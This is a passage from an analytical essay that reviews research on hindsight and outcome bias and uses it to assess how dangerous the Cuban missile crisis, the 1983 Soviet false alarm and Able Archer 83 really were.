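Fischhoff tested whether people notice how knowing an ending affects their judgment. He gave 80 other students the stories with endings and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the outcome they had read as more likely than students who had read no ending did, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 percentage points higher than those who had not. People who ask what Kennedy's advisers should have foreseen face a similar task, because they must estimate how likely each outcome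 seemed before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

The Gurkha story, the best known of the four, showed almost no effect in the second experiment. Reading an outcome raised its judged likelihood by only about one point on average, and slightly lowered it for two of the four endings. Fischhoff could think of no explanation except chance. The other three stories produced nearly all of the effect.

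### Remembered predictions

Participants in the missile crisis later recalled opinions they had held at the time. Fischhoff and Beyth studied this kind of recall in 1972, when President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow. Before the trips, Israeli students estimated the probability of fifteen possible results of each one, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. They did not know they would be asked again. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers asked roughly 120 of the students to recall their estimates or, if they had forgotten them, to give the ones they would have made before the trips. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

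About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. Based on the line the researchers fitted to the answers, a student who had originally given an event a 20 percent chance would remember giving it about 61 percent if they believed it had happened, and about 20 percent if they believed it had not.

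The effect was much weaker for events that did not happen. Only 57 percent of the students remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they actually had, which is close to what chance would produce. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may hardly notice when something fails to happen. They also noted that the Nixon trips were famous for producing less than observers had expected, so students may have remembered being surprised by what did not happen. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how people judge a nuclear war that did not happen than about how they judge a settlement that did.

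The students also forgot how often they had been wrong. By their own account of events, 10 percent of the things they had given no chance happened, as did 16 percent of those they had given a 5 percent chance. In the forecasts they remembered making, very few unlikely events had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth explained why this makes it harder to learn. If someone gives an event a 30 percent chance, it happens, and he remembers having said 50 percent, he will resolve to be ready next time for anything with a 50 percent chance. The next 30 percent event will then catch him unprepared again. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the finding to intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events.

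### Absorbing the outcome

Fischhoff favored the explanation that people fit an outcome into everything else they know as soon as they hear it. They do this so naturally that they don't notice, and afterwards they cannot recover their earlier state of mind. He also suggested that people who know an ending may reason backward from it, which hides how events could have gone differently. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, without seeing where one would have got lost coming in.

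*Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), reports that learning an outcome strengthens the memories that agree with it and leaves the others inactive. In one study it describes, people read about a romantic encounter, and some of them also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who knew the ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it. People then build a causal story from what they remember, and the bias is stronger when the story is better. They also judge an outcome to have been more likely when it is easy to explain.

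Motives can also strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. People like to think that the world is predictable and that they understood it, but someone blamed for a disaster has good reason to say that nobody could have seen it coming. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who controlled events tend to say this, while bystanders tend to claim that they knew. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and concluded that motives were probably not the main cause of the bias.

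Hindsight bias covers three claims about a past event: that it had to happen (inevitability), that one could have known it would happen (foreseeability), and that one predicted it (memory). Roese and Vohs treat these as levels that influence one another but have partly separate causes. The three can move in opposite directions. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an experiment in which people's memories of their own expectations shifted 7.2 points toward the outcome, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before they knew it.

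The distinction helps in assessing testimony about 1962. When Dillon said in 1987 that he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange, he was reporting a memory, which could be checked only against a record from October 1962. A historian who argues that Khrushchev was bound to back down is claiming that the settlement was inevitable, and no diary or tape of Dillon's opinions could show whether that is true.

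### How well the finding has held up

Psychologists often measure the effect of knowing an outcome as *d*, the gap between the average answers of people who know it and people who do not, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a person who does not about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. An earlier review by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a similar effect, a correlation of 0.17, which they called small and which converts to a *d* of about 0.35.

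Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely replicated two classic experiments. In the first, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The replication, with 890 participants, found an average effect size of *d* = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. In the second, from a 1977 paper by Slovic and Fischhoff, people who had learned the first result of a scientific experiment thought it more likely to recur than people who had only imagined that result. The replication, with 608 participants, found an effect size of *d* = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

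In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's "as if you had not known" experiment with 431 people in Brazil, after registering their plan in advance. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was *d* = 0.12, and they concluded that the experiment does not replicate well.

| Evidence | Size | Effect (*d*) | How often the person who knows gives the higher estimate |
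|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | about 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues, Fischhoff's experiment | 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment | 608 people | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |

FORRT lists a second failed replication of Fischhoff's experiment, by Pinto in 2024, but its title and wording are so close to those of the Brazilian study that it is probably the same work. One failure does not outweigh the other results in the table, but it suggests, as the odd result for the Gurkha passage did in 1975, that the size of the bias depends heavily on the stories, the participants or the wording.

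Guilbault and colleagues found a larger bias for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, and a larger bias for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. The missile crisis was a real event and its outcome was not neutral, so the typical laboratory figure may be too high for it. In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff is more confident, writing that later studies have found the bias in many settings, inside and outside the laboratory.

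### Judging a decision by its result

People with outcome bias judge the quality of a decision by its result, even if they know exactly what the odds were. This differs from hindsight bias, which is misjudging how likely the result was, though *Looking Backward And Forward* (2016), a review of hindsight research, lists outcome bias among the other names for hindsight bias.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in 1988 with medical cases, in a first experiment on only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people, using one of the cases, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. In that case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Either the patient or his physician decides to go ahead,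 depending on the version. Half of the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed.

Taken at face value, the figures favor the operation, which gives a 92 percent chance of living to about 70 and an 8 percent chance of dying at 55. The average age at death is 68.8 with the operation and 65 without it. How the operation turns out doesn't change that calculation. Yet on a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision at 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect of the outcome was larger when the physician had made the decision (*d* of 1.10) than when the patient had (0.77). Participants had to answer a question about the 8 percent risk correctly before they could start rating, so they did not simply misjudge the odds.

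Only 44 people said that the result should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher than the unsuccessful one, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought it should count, so by their own standards they were not making a mistake. Counting the result is reasonable when the observer does not know what the decision-maker knew, because a good result is then some evidence of good judgment. In this experiment, however, the participants knew everything relevant. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study from outside the laboratory, which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it gave them almost no useful information.

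Both errors can affect the same judgment. Schlesinger's praise for Kennedy's "matchlessly calibrated" handling of the Cuban missile crisis may have come partly from a belief that the risk had been small and partly from the policy's success. Correcting his estimate of the risk would remove only the first influence.

### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's 2025 review. His earlier instruction to ignore the ending cut the bias only from 10.8 points to 9.2. Training did no better in at least one recent study. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people learned to judge their own abilities more accurately, but their memory of how confident they had been still shifted toward how well they had done.

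Roese and Vohs recommend "consider the opposite", a method in which people explain how an outcome that did not happen could have come about. In a 1988 study, physicians read a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and the correct one. Those who first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. The method has also worked in accounting and law, and in the political research of Philip Tetlock, who has studied how experts judge the missile crisis.

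Imagining other outcomes can also backfire. People who had to think of two ways things could have gone differently showed less hindsight bias, but people who had to think of ten found it hard and took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three. The kind of alternative also matters. Thinking "she might have won" makes a tennis player's defeat seem less certain, but thinking "she would have won if she had trained harder" neatly explains the defeat and can make it seem more certain.

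Across the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues analyzed, hindsight bias was no smaller in experiments that tried to reduce it than in the others. Their average combines many methods, some as weak as a warning, so considering the opposite may still work. But Roese and Vohs go too far when they call it consistently effective.

Expertise does not reliably reduce the bias either. The 1991 review found less bias in people familiar with the task, but the 2004 review, which defined experts more strictly, found no connection between expertise and bias.

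Writing a forecast down lets a person check it later, but seems to do little by itself to reduce hindsight bias. In the Nixon study, students who had never made predictions were asked afterwards what they would have said, and their answers leaned toward the outcome about as much as those of students who had made predictions. For *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, as Rubin recounts in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Those who had publicly recorded their hypotheses before seeing the data found their results no more or less expected than those who had not. Blank and colleagues concluded that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. Their survey fits that view, but they did not measure what the scientists expected beforehand, so it cannot show how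 biased either group was.

People may be better at setting an outcome aside than Fischhoff's students were, if the task makes clear the difference between judging with hindsight and judging without it. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged an outcome with hindsight and gave it an average probability of 58.85 percent. When the experimenters then asked them to judge it as if they didn't know what had happened, the average fell to 49.22 percent, about what people gave when they made the foresight judgment first. Some participants may have worked out what the experimenters wanted, but they could still estimate an uninformed judgment reasonably well when they had to give both.

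Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study of outcome bias in which people relied less on results if they first had to consider what the decision-makers had intended. Fischhoff makes a similar suggestion about hindsight bias in his 2025 review, but says only that it might help to reconstruct how things looked to people at the time.

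## Does hindsight make past crises look safer or more dangerous than they were?

Bundy put the chance of nuclear war in October 1962 at one in a hundred, and Ellsberg thought it was far higher. Both could be right, because Bundy based his estimate on what American officials knew at the time, while Ellsberg also considered the Soviet torpedoes and warheads that he learned about decades later. Hindsight affects these two kinds of estimate differently, and it does not always make the past look safer.

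### Two kinds of past risk

Suppose a truck driver crosses a bridge of a type that engineers give one chance in 1,000 of collapsing under a truck. An inspector later finds that this bridge had a hidden crack, and cracked bridges collapse one time in 20. The risk was one in 1,000 given what was known at the time and one in 20 given what is known now. Both figures can be right, because the engineers may have allowed for cracks without knowing which bridges had them. They may have known that one such bridge in 100 has a crack and that a sound one collapses one time in 2,000, which gives an overall risk of about one in 1,000.

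The nuclear torpedo on B-59 does not by itself show that Bundy was wrong. Judged by the information available at the time, he would have been wrong if he had made no allowance for such weapons, like an engineer who put the risk at one in 2,000 without knowing about cracks. Nitze seems to have made that mistake, since he thought the submarines stopped being a threat once the navy had forced them to surface. As evidence of the weapons on land, officials had McCone's warning.

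The bridge example also helps to explain why the news from the archives seems mostly bad. If inspectors checked 100 such bridges, they would find 99 sound and lower the estimated risk for each of those from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Newspapers would report the cracked bridge and ignore the other 99. Historians have also found reassuring facts about 1962, such as the small size of the Soviet missile force, but these make duller stories than B-59, and readers are less likely to have heard of them.

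A risk figure based on the archives also needs a cutoff time. Given everything now known, including how the crisis ended, the chance of nuclear war in October 1962 is zero, so a historian has to choose a moment, accept the facts already in place by then and treat everything afterwards as undecided. On the morning of 27 October, B-59 had a nuclear torpedo, a suffering crew and a hot-tempered captain. By midnight, according to Ketov, Arkhipov was standing beside the captain on the tower and could see that the Americans were only signaling. The later the cutoff, the more the estimate reflects the actual outcome. Two historians who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about the risk because they chose different cutoffs.

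Judging Kennedy's decisions requires an estimate of the risk based on the information available at the time. But to decide whether more crises like this one would be too dangerous, we need an estimate that includes what the archives later revealed, because the next crisis will also have hidden facts.

### How each estimate goes wrong

People tend to think that nuclear war was never likely in past crises because none followed. A peaceful ending is only weak evidence for that view. Suppose an observer of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis thought it equally likely that the risk of nuclear war was 1 percent or 10 percent, for an average of 5.5 percent. Peace would follow 99 times in 100 in the first case and 90 times in 100 in the second. After the crisis ended peacefully, the observer should favor the lower figure by only about 52 to 48, and the average should fall only to 5.3 percent.

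A peaceful outcome is stronger evidence against very high estimates than against low ones. If the observer had given equal weight to 1 percent and 50 percent, peace should lower his average from 25.5 to about 17 percent. The settlement of 1962 is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who says that nuclear war was more likely than not, but it barely helps us choose between Bundy's one in a hundred and Nitze's one in ten.

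Readers also misjudge leaders by using information the leaders did not have. Once readers know about the hidden escalation paths, they find it hard to imagine not knowing about them, and the leaders seem blind for having missed them. ExComm's plan to bomb any anti-aircraft site that shot down a U-2 looks reckless to someone who knows that a Soviet general might fire without Moscow's permission, but the officials who made the plan did not suspect that. Hindsight can also make leaders look better than they should. Kennedy's refusal to invade seems wiser now that historians have counted the tactical warheads, but he did not know that count when he refused.

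Stories about how war might have started raise estimates of the risk. A book about close calls describes many detailed paths to war. Readers who add up the probabilities without allowing for overlap between the paths, or for the way vivid detail makes a path seem more likely, can end up with a total that is much too high.

Knowing that a crisis ended peacefully makes it look safer, and vivid stories about it make it look more dangerous, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Someone who knows only that the crisis ended peacefully will probably rate the danger too low, while someone who has just finished a book about Arkhipov may rate it too high.

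### Experts on the missile crisis

In 2001 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, which tested how specialists in world politics handle these pressures. A covering law is a general rule that explains many events, such as the rule that nuclear weapons make governments too careful to fight one another. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, and a close-call counterfactual is a claim that a small change would have produced a very different result.

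Tetlock and Lebow first asked 86 experts about their general beliefs and about particular close calls. Experts who put more trust in nuclear deterrence more readily dismissed claims that the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear. Tetlock has described three ways in which experts usually dismiss such claims, and all three can be applied to B-59. They can deny that the starting point could easily have been different (Savitsky would never have given a firing order). They can accept that it could have been, but deny that the change would have led to disaster (the crew would not have fired, or Kennedy would not have retaliated). Or they can accept both and argue that something else would soon have put events back on course (the leaders would have stopped after one explosion at sea).

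Each of these replies may be correct. An expert with strong evidence for deterrence should be slow to accept a shaky story that contradicts it, just as a doctor should doubt a single report of a miracle cure. But experts reason in a circle when they judge close calls implausible because of their theory and then count the shortage of plausible close calls as support for it. Experts who distrust deterrence can make the same mistake by accepting weak stories because they expect disasters, then treating those stories as evidence for their view. A correlation between experts' theories and their judgments does not show which group is closer to the truth.

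The next two experiments were about the missile crisis itself. In the first, 76 experts looked back at the crisis. One group estimated how likely a peaceful ending had been as the days passed, and a separate group estimated how likely a more violent one had been. Since the crisis had to end one way or the other, the two averages should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.19.

For example, if the first group had given peace a 75 percent chance, the second group would have given violence 44 percent, rather than the remaining 25 percent. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler developed to explain why unpacking raises estimates, predicts that people will be consistent when they face only two possibilities, but the experts were not. Those who thought about peace probably looked for reasons why it came, such as the leaders' fear of war, while those who thought about violence looked for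 ways it could have started. A historian who begins by asking why the crisis ended peacefully is in the same position as the first group.

In the second experiment, Tetlock and Lebow had some of 64 experts "unpack" the violent endings before judging them, splitting them into narrower cases by such things as whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. In the control group, which did no unpacking, the chances of peace and of violence added up to 1.12. Among experts who unpacked the violent endings and were comfortable with ambiguity, they added up to 1.38. The exercise thus distorted the judgments of the people who dislike neat explanations. This group was small because the 64 experts were divided by both task and temperament, so the exact figure of 1.38 is less reliable than the direction of the change.

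Tetlock and Lebow treat unpacking, or working out specific ways a crisis could have turned violent, as both a cure for hindsight bias and a source of error. People who do it stop thinking that the crisis was bound to end well, and laboratory studies of hindsight found the same benefit in asking people to consider the opposite. But the experts who did it assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes that added up to 138 percent instead of 100.

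Probabilities that add up to 100 percent can still be inaccurate. An expert who gives peace 100 percent and violence zero is consistent but may be badly wrong. Scaling the numbers down until they add up doesn't help much either. Suppose an expert gives peace 80 percent and, after unpacking, gives violence 58 percent. Dividing both by 1.38 gives 58 and 42. Without unpacking, the same expert might have given violence 32 percent, and scaling would then give 71 and 29. Both pairs are consistent, but one puts the risk of violence at 42 percent and the other at 29 percent, and the arithmetic cannot show which is closer to the truth.

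That depends on whether the specific cases reminded the expert of real dangers or only made the same dangers easier to picture. The test with the car-fault diagram could separate the two because the researchers knew which causes they had removed, but nobody has a complete list of the ways October 1962 could have led to war. The figures of 1.19 and 1.38 still show that an expert's estimate of the danger depends heavily on how someone asks for it, and participants' estimates from the 1980s probably did too.

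### Luck and overconfidence

Lebow later became one of the two main defenders of the view that luck helped prevent nuclear war, along with Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris. In the abstract of their handbook chapter *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and Pelopidas, 2023), they argue that rigorous counterfactual analysis shows the risks of unintended escalation were higher than most people assume.

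Lebow's earlier work with Tetlock gives a reason for caution about this claim. Counterfactual analysis is a form of unpacking, which can raise an expert's estimate without any new evidence. The method would therefore tend to lead analysts to conclude that the danger was higher than people think, even if it had been low. Much depends on the rigor of the analysis, particularly whether the analyst also unpacks the ways each chain of events could have stopped. For B-59, that would mean examining the officers who might have objected, the time needed to ready the torpedo and the chance that it would miss as carefully as the heat and the explosions.

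*Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) makes a separate argument that does not depend on estimating probabilities. It defines nuclear luck in a way that separates it from good management. Roughly, people were lucky when something other than successful control prevented a nuclear explosion, or when control had to fail for the explosion not to happen. Ketov's account of B-59 fits this definition well. If the captain's order did not get below because a signaling officer was stuck in a stairway, then a breakdown in the boat's chain of command made a nuclear explosion less likely. The Cuban gunners who kept missing low-flying American planes also fit, because their misses did not result from any decision by Kennedy or Khrushchev.

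Pelopidas also co-wrote a 2014 Chatham House report on cases of near nuclear use, which concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals had several times saved the day, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. Arkhipov is the obvious hero for this argument, but he is an awkward example of disobedience because Savitsky was the one exceeding his instructions. Arkhipov was helping to enforce the rules when he calmed Savitsky down.

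Officials who took part in the crisis also spoke of luck, but they meant different things by it. McNamara said in the documentary film *The Fog of War* that "we lucked out", meaning that rational men had come very close to destroying their societies. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had urged Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, published an article in 1969 with "plain dumb luck" in its title. He thought that Kennedy's policy had been too weak and had worked only because Khrushchev handled the crisis badly. Only McNamara's remark supports Pelopidas's argument, because Acheson thought it was lucky that a blockade was enough to remove the missiles, not that war was avoided.

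Overconfidence is the consequence that worries Pelopidas most. If leaders credit their own control for an outcome they owed partly to chance, they will expect to control the next crisis too. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) used French archives on the missile crisis to examine this failure to learn. He chose France because some sources of overconfidence are especially strong there. He also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. Douglas Dillon's view that there was no real risk in 1962 supports his argument. Pelopidas added that the problem had become more pressing because the last of the crisis's senior witnesses had died.

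McDermott gives psychological reasons to expect the same mistake from newer nuclear powers. The biases she lists as affecting leaders' decisions include overconfidence and the illusion of validity, the feeling that a judgment must be right because the evidence makes a coherent story. A crisis that ends well makes a very coherent story, and there may be nobody to question it in the many new nuclear states with personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion do little to check the leader.

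### Caution and safeguards

Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, takes the opposite view. His *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017) reviews several dozen alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945 and concludes that none came close to nuclear war. He thinks human prudence and effective safeguards are enough to explain why no government has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. The American political scientist John Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* that alarm about nuclear weapons has been excessive from the start, and that leaders who remembered the Second World War already wanted to avoid a third world war.

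Tertrais and Mueller differ about why leaders were cautious. Tertrais credits nuclear deterrence, and in a later book, reviewed in Nonfiction.fr's *The past and future of nuclear deterrence*, he argues that possession of the bomb helped to preserve peace. Mueller thinks that the major powers would have avoided a world war without it. This difference affects how much reassurance their accounts offer about the future. If memories of 1945 kept leaders careful, the caution may weaken as those memories fade. If the weapons did, it should last, unless Pelopidas is right to doubt that they reliably cause fear.

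The fullest case that the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was less dangerous than commonly believed is *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, by the lawyer Theodore Voorhees. He argues that much of the threatening language was posturing, that neither leader intended to start a nuclear war, and that each was strong enough at home to prevent one. *Nuclear Folly*, a review in The American Scholar of Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, places Voorhees at the opposite end of the debate from Plokhy, who holds that the world came to the brink of nuclear war. In *Defensive, Not Aggressive*, Cockburn (2021) found Voorhees convincing but did not expect him to change the consensus among historians, which is closer to Plokhy's view.

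Voorhees's evidence about the leaders is good. On the last weekend, both men chose not to escalate at almost every point where they could have. Anyone who thinks they were being dragged toward war has to explain why they consistently acted with more caution as the danger grew.

Ellsberg agrees that both leaders were determined to avoid nuclear war, but he disagrees with Voorhees about how much their determination could control. A strong position at home helped Kennedy overrule his generals and may have helped Khrushchev explain a retreat, but it gave neither leader control over a submarine with a poor radio connection.

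Tertrais and Mueller can reply that an incident is not enough by itself to start a war. After the shootdown, the decision went back to Kennedy, and he waited. After Maultsby's flight, Soviet commanders did not treat a lone aircraft as the start of an attack. If a nuclear torpedo had sunk an American destroyer, Kennedy would still have had to choose what to do next, and by then he had shown restraint. On this view, leaders could avoid war without preventing every accident, as long as they did not escalate in response.

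This reply is strong for the shootdown, since the record shows that Kennedy had planned to respond to such an attack with bombing and then held back. It is much weaker for a nuclear explosion at sea. The shootdown on 27 October killed one pilot, and Kennedy was already under pressure from the Joint Chiefs to attack. A nuclear strike on a warship would have killed hundreds of American sailors, and no president has ever had to respond to one. Using Kennedy's restraint in the first case to predict restraint in the second assumes that the much larger attack would not have made him retaliate. Firing a nuclear torpedo at a destroyer would also have been nuclear use in itself, whatever followed.

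The skeptics also have a fair complaint about the word "luck". Navies use selection, training and rank to produce officers who stay calm under pressure, so it's odd to call it luck when one does. Someone who attributes peace to luck can also describe any peaceful outcome as a fortunate escape, so no amount of peace will prove him wrong. But explanations based on prudence have the same problem. Tertrais can explain any incident that ended peacefully by saying that somebody was prudent or that a safeguard worked, even if several other safeguards had already failed.

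The two sides might be able to test their disagreement by counting the safeguards that were left. For each incident that ended peacefully, a historian can ask what stopped it and what would have had to fail next. Maultsby's flight had several safeguards left, since the fighters never met. B-59 had fewer, especially if the order had reached the torpedo officer. The shootdown happened despite Moscow's orders, and Kennedy's patience was the remaining safeguard, though even a retaliatory raid would have been several steps short of nuclear use. If most alleged close calls had many independent safeguards left, Tertrais would be right about most of them, and Pelopidas could still be right about the rest.

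Bennett, a political scientist, recommends comparing crises in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons with crises in which they hardly considered it, which could show what makes the difference. He warns that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete set because governments keep some evidence classified. Tertrais's conclusion that nothing has come close therefore covers only the incidents that have come to light, and a similar review in 1990 would have left out B-59.

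Even critics of nuclear alarm tend to make an exception for the 1962 missile crisis. Gavin (2020) argues in *How Dangerous?* that history gives little support to many warnings about nuclear weapons, but he calls the crisis arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. Stigler (2016), writing about the harm done by exaggerated threats in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war may have been too pessimistic. He still finds it sobering that a president would begin a confrontation while believing war was that likely. Even a wrong estimate matters because a leader acts on it, and a president who thinks war is nearly certain may see less to lose by striking first.

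### Reading a near miss as a success

Before 2003, foam debris struck space shuttles during many launches, and they landed safely. Then a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The earlier strikes had been warnings, but NASA had come to see foam as a maintenance problem. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on why organizations learn so little from such events.

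They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, who had more reason than most to recognize the pattern. Both groups rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the manager of the success, even though chance had helped prevent a failure, and rated both well above the manager of the failure.

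This resembles outcome bias, but participants who read about a near miss also learned that something had gone wrong. That should have lowered their opinion of the manager even though the mission survived, but it had little effect.

In further experiments, participants chose between a safer course and a riskier one. All of them received data on how often the equipment had failed, and some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more likely to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley explain the difference by distinguishing calculated risk, the probability a person would work out from the data, from felt risk, the sense of danger that guides the choice. People who read about the near misses felt safer without having calculated a lower probability.

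Feeling safer after surviving something can be reasonable. If a person does not know how dangerous an activity is, each safe outcome is weak evidence that the danger is small, as with the observer unsure whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that it did not account for their participants' behavior. The participants' willingness to take risks changed because of how they felt about the hazard.

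Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people less cautious or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions the next time, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more. The pattern held for several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of experience.

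Americans read the missile crisis in both ways. The Pentagon analysts who called it "a controlled conflict" saw a disaster that did not occur, as Nitze had in the Berlin crisis of 1961. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had been closer to the decisions, behaved more like people who had seen a disaster almost happen. Within a year their governments had set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both leaders had other reasons for wanting these agreements, so the crisis was probably not the only cause.

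The experiments on near misses can't settle whether Kennedy or his analysts judged the danger better. Dillon and Tinsley wrote their own scenarios, so they knew that chance had saved the mission. Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree about whether chance played that role in real incidents. An official who felt safer after an incident would be equally sure in either case, but would have learned the correct lesson only if Tertrais is right that it was not a near miss. If Pelopidas is right, the official had become more dangerous.

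## Does the argument hold for later standoffs?

The evidence for hidden danger so far comes from the Cuban missile crisis, the most frightening crisis of the Cold War. Later standoffs offer a fairer test: the autumn of 1983, the clashes between India and Pakistan in 2019 and 2025, and the war in Ukraine in late 2022. The important questions about each are which dangers leaders saw, which they missed, when the missed dangers became public, and who disputes them.

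### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signaled that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the warning center near Moscow that night. The alarm was false, and it came at a tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

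Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Russia Matters, he reasoned that a real attack would be massive, and his monitors showed only five missiles. Ground radars, which look for missiles rising above the horizon, had found nothing. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds for launches. Moscow kept the incident secret until the early 1990s, so American leaders did not know about it, just as Kennedy had not known about the nuclear torpedoes.

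The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov telephoned to say that it was wrong. At least three command centers were above his, ending with the General Staff, and only the top leadership could have ordered a launch. In the popular version, Petrov instead kept the news from his superiors and so prevented a nuclear war. *Ellsberg on Nuclear War and Ukraine* (Ellsberg, 2022) describes him and Arkhipov in roughly this way.

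If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the result would have depended partly on whether the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. Some specialists on the Soviet forces say it was not. They say an alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that readied the missiles, and nobody would have fired them until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. But CIA analysts, relying heavily on secret Warsaw Pact writings, concluded that the Soviets did have a doctrine of launch on warning, in a report that the National Security Archive published in November 2025. A doctrine partly describes what a government hopes to be able to do, though, and even a government with this one would have wanted more evidence than an alarm showing five missiles that radar had not detected.

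The General Staff accepted Petrov's judgment at once. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that commanders who really expected an American attack would have challenged it. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the alarm looked nothing like the overwhelming strike those commanders would have feared.

Petrov made a good decision under pressure, without knowing what his superiors would do. The chance that a mistake by him would have started a war was probably small, because so many people could still have caught it. In that respect, his case looks more like Maultsby's stray flight than like B-59.

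### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced releasing nuclear weapons. It was the last in a series of maneuvers that had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe by air. In the script, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe and finally with an all-out attack. The 1983 exercise used new message formats, and unlike earlier versions it simulated raising NATO's forces from normal readiness to general alert.

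Leonard Perroots was then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, a memorandum he wrote on leaving the service, Perroots (1989) says that on the morning of 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order covered every regiment, that meant at least 108 aircraft. One squadron had asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, and Perroots's analysts guessed that its crews were loading real weapons for war.

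His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the actual readiness of American aircraft. Perroots said the evidence did not justify it. On 2 December another report arrived, from a source too sensitive for quick distribution. The Soviet Fourth Air Army, in Poland, had also gone on alert, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that if he had known this in November, he was not sure what advice he would have given.

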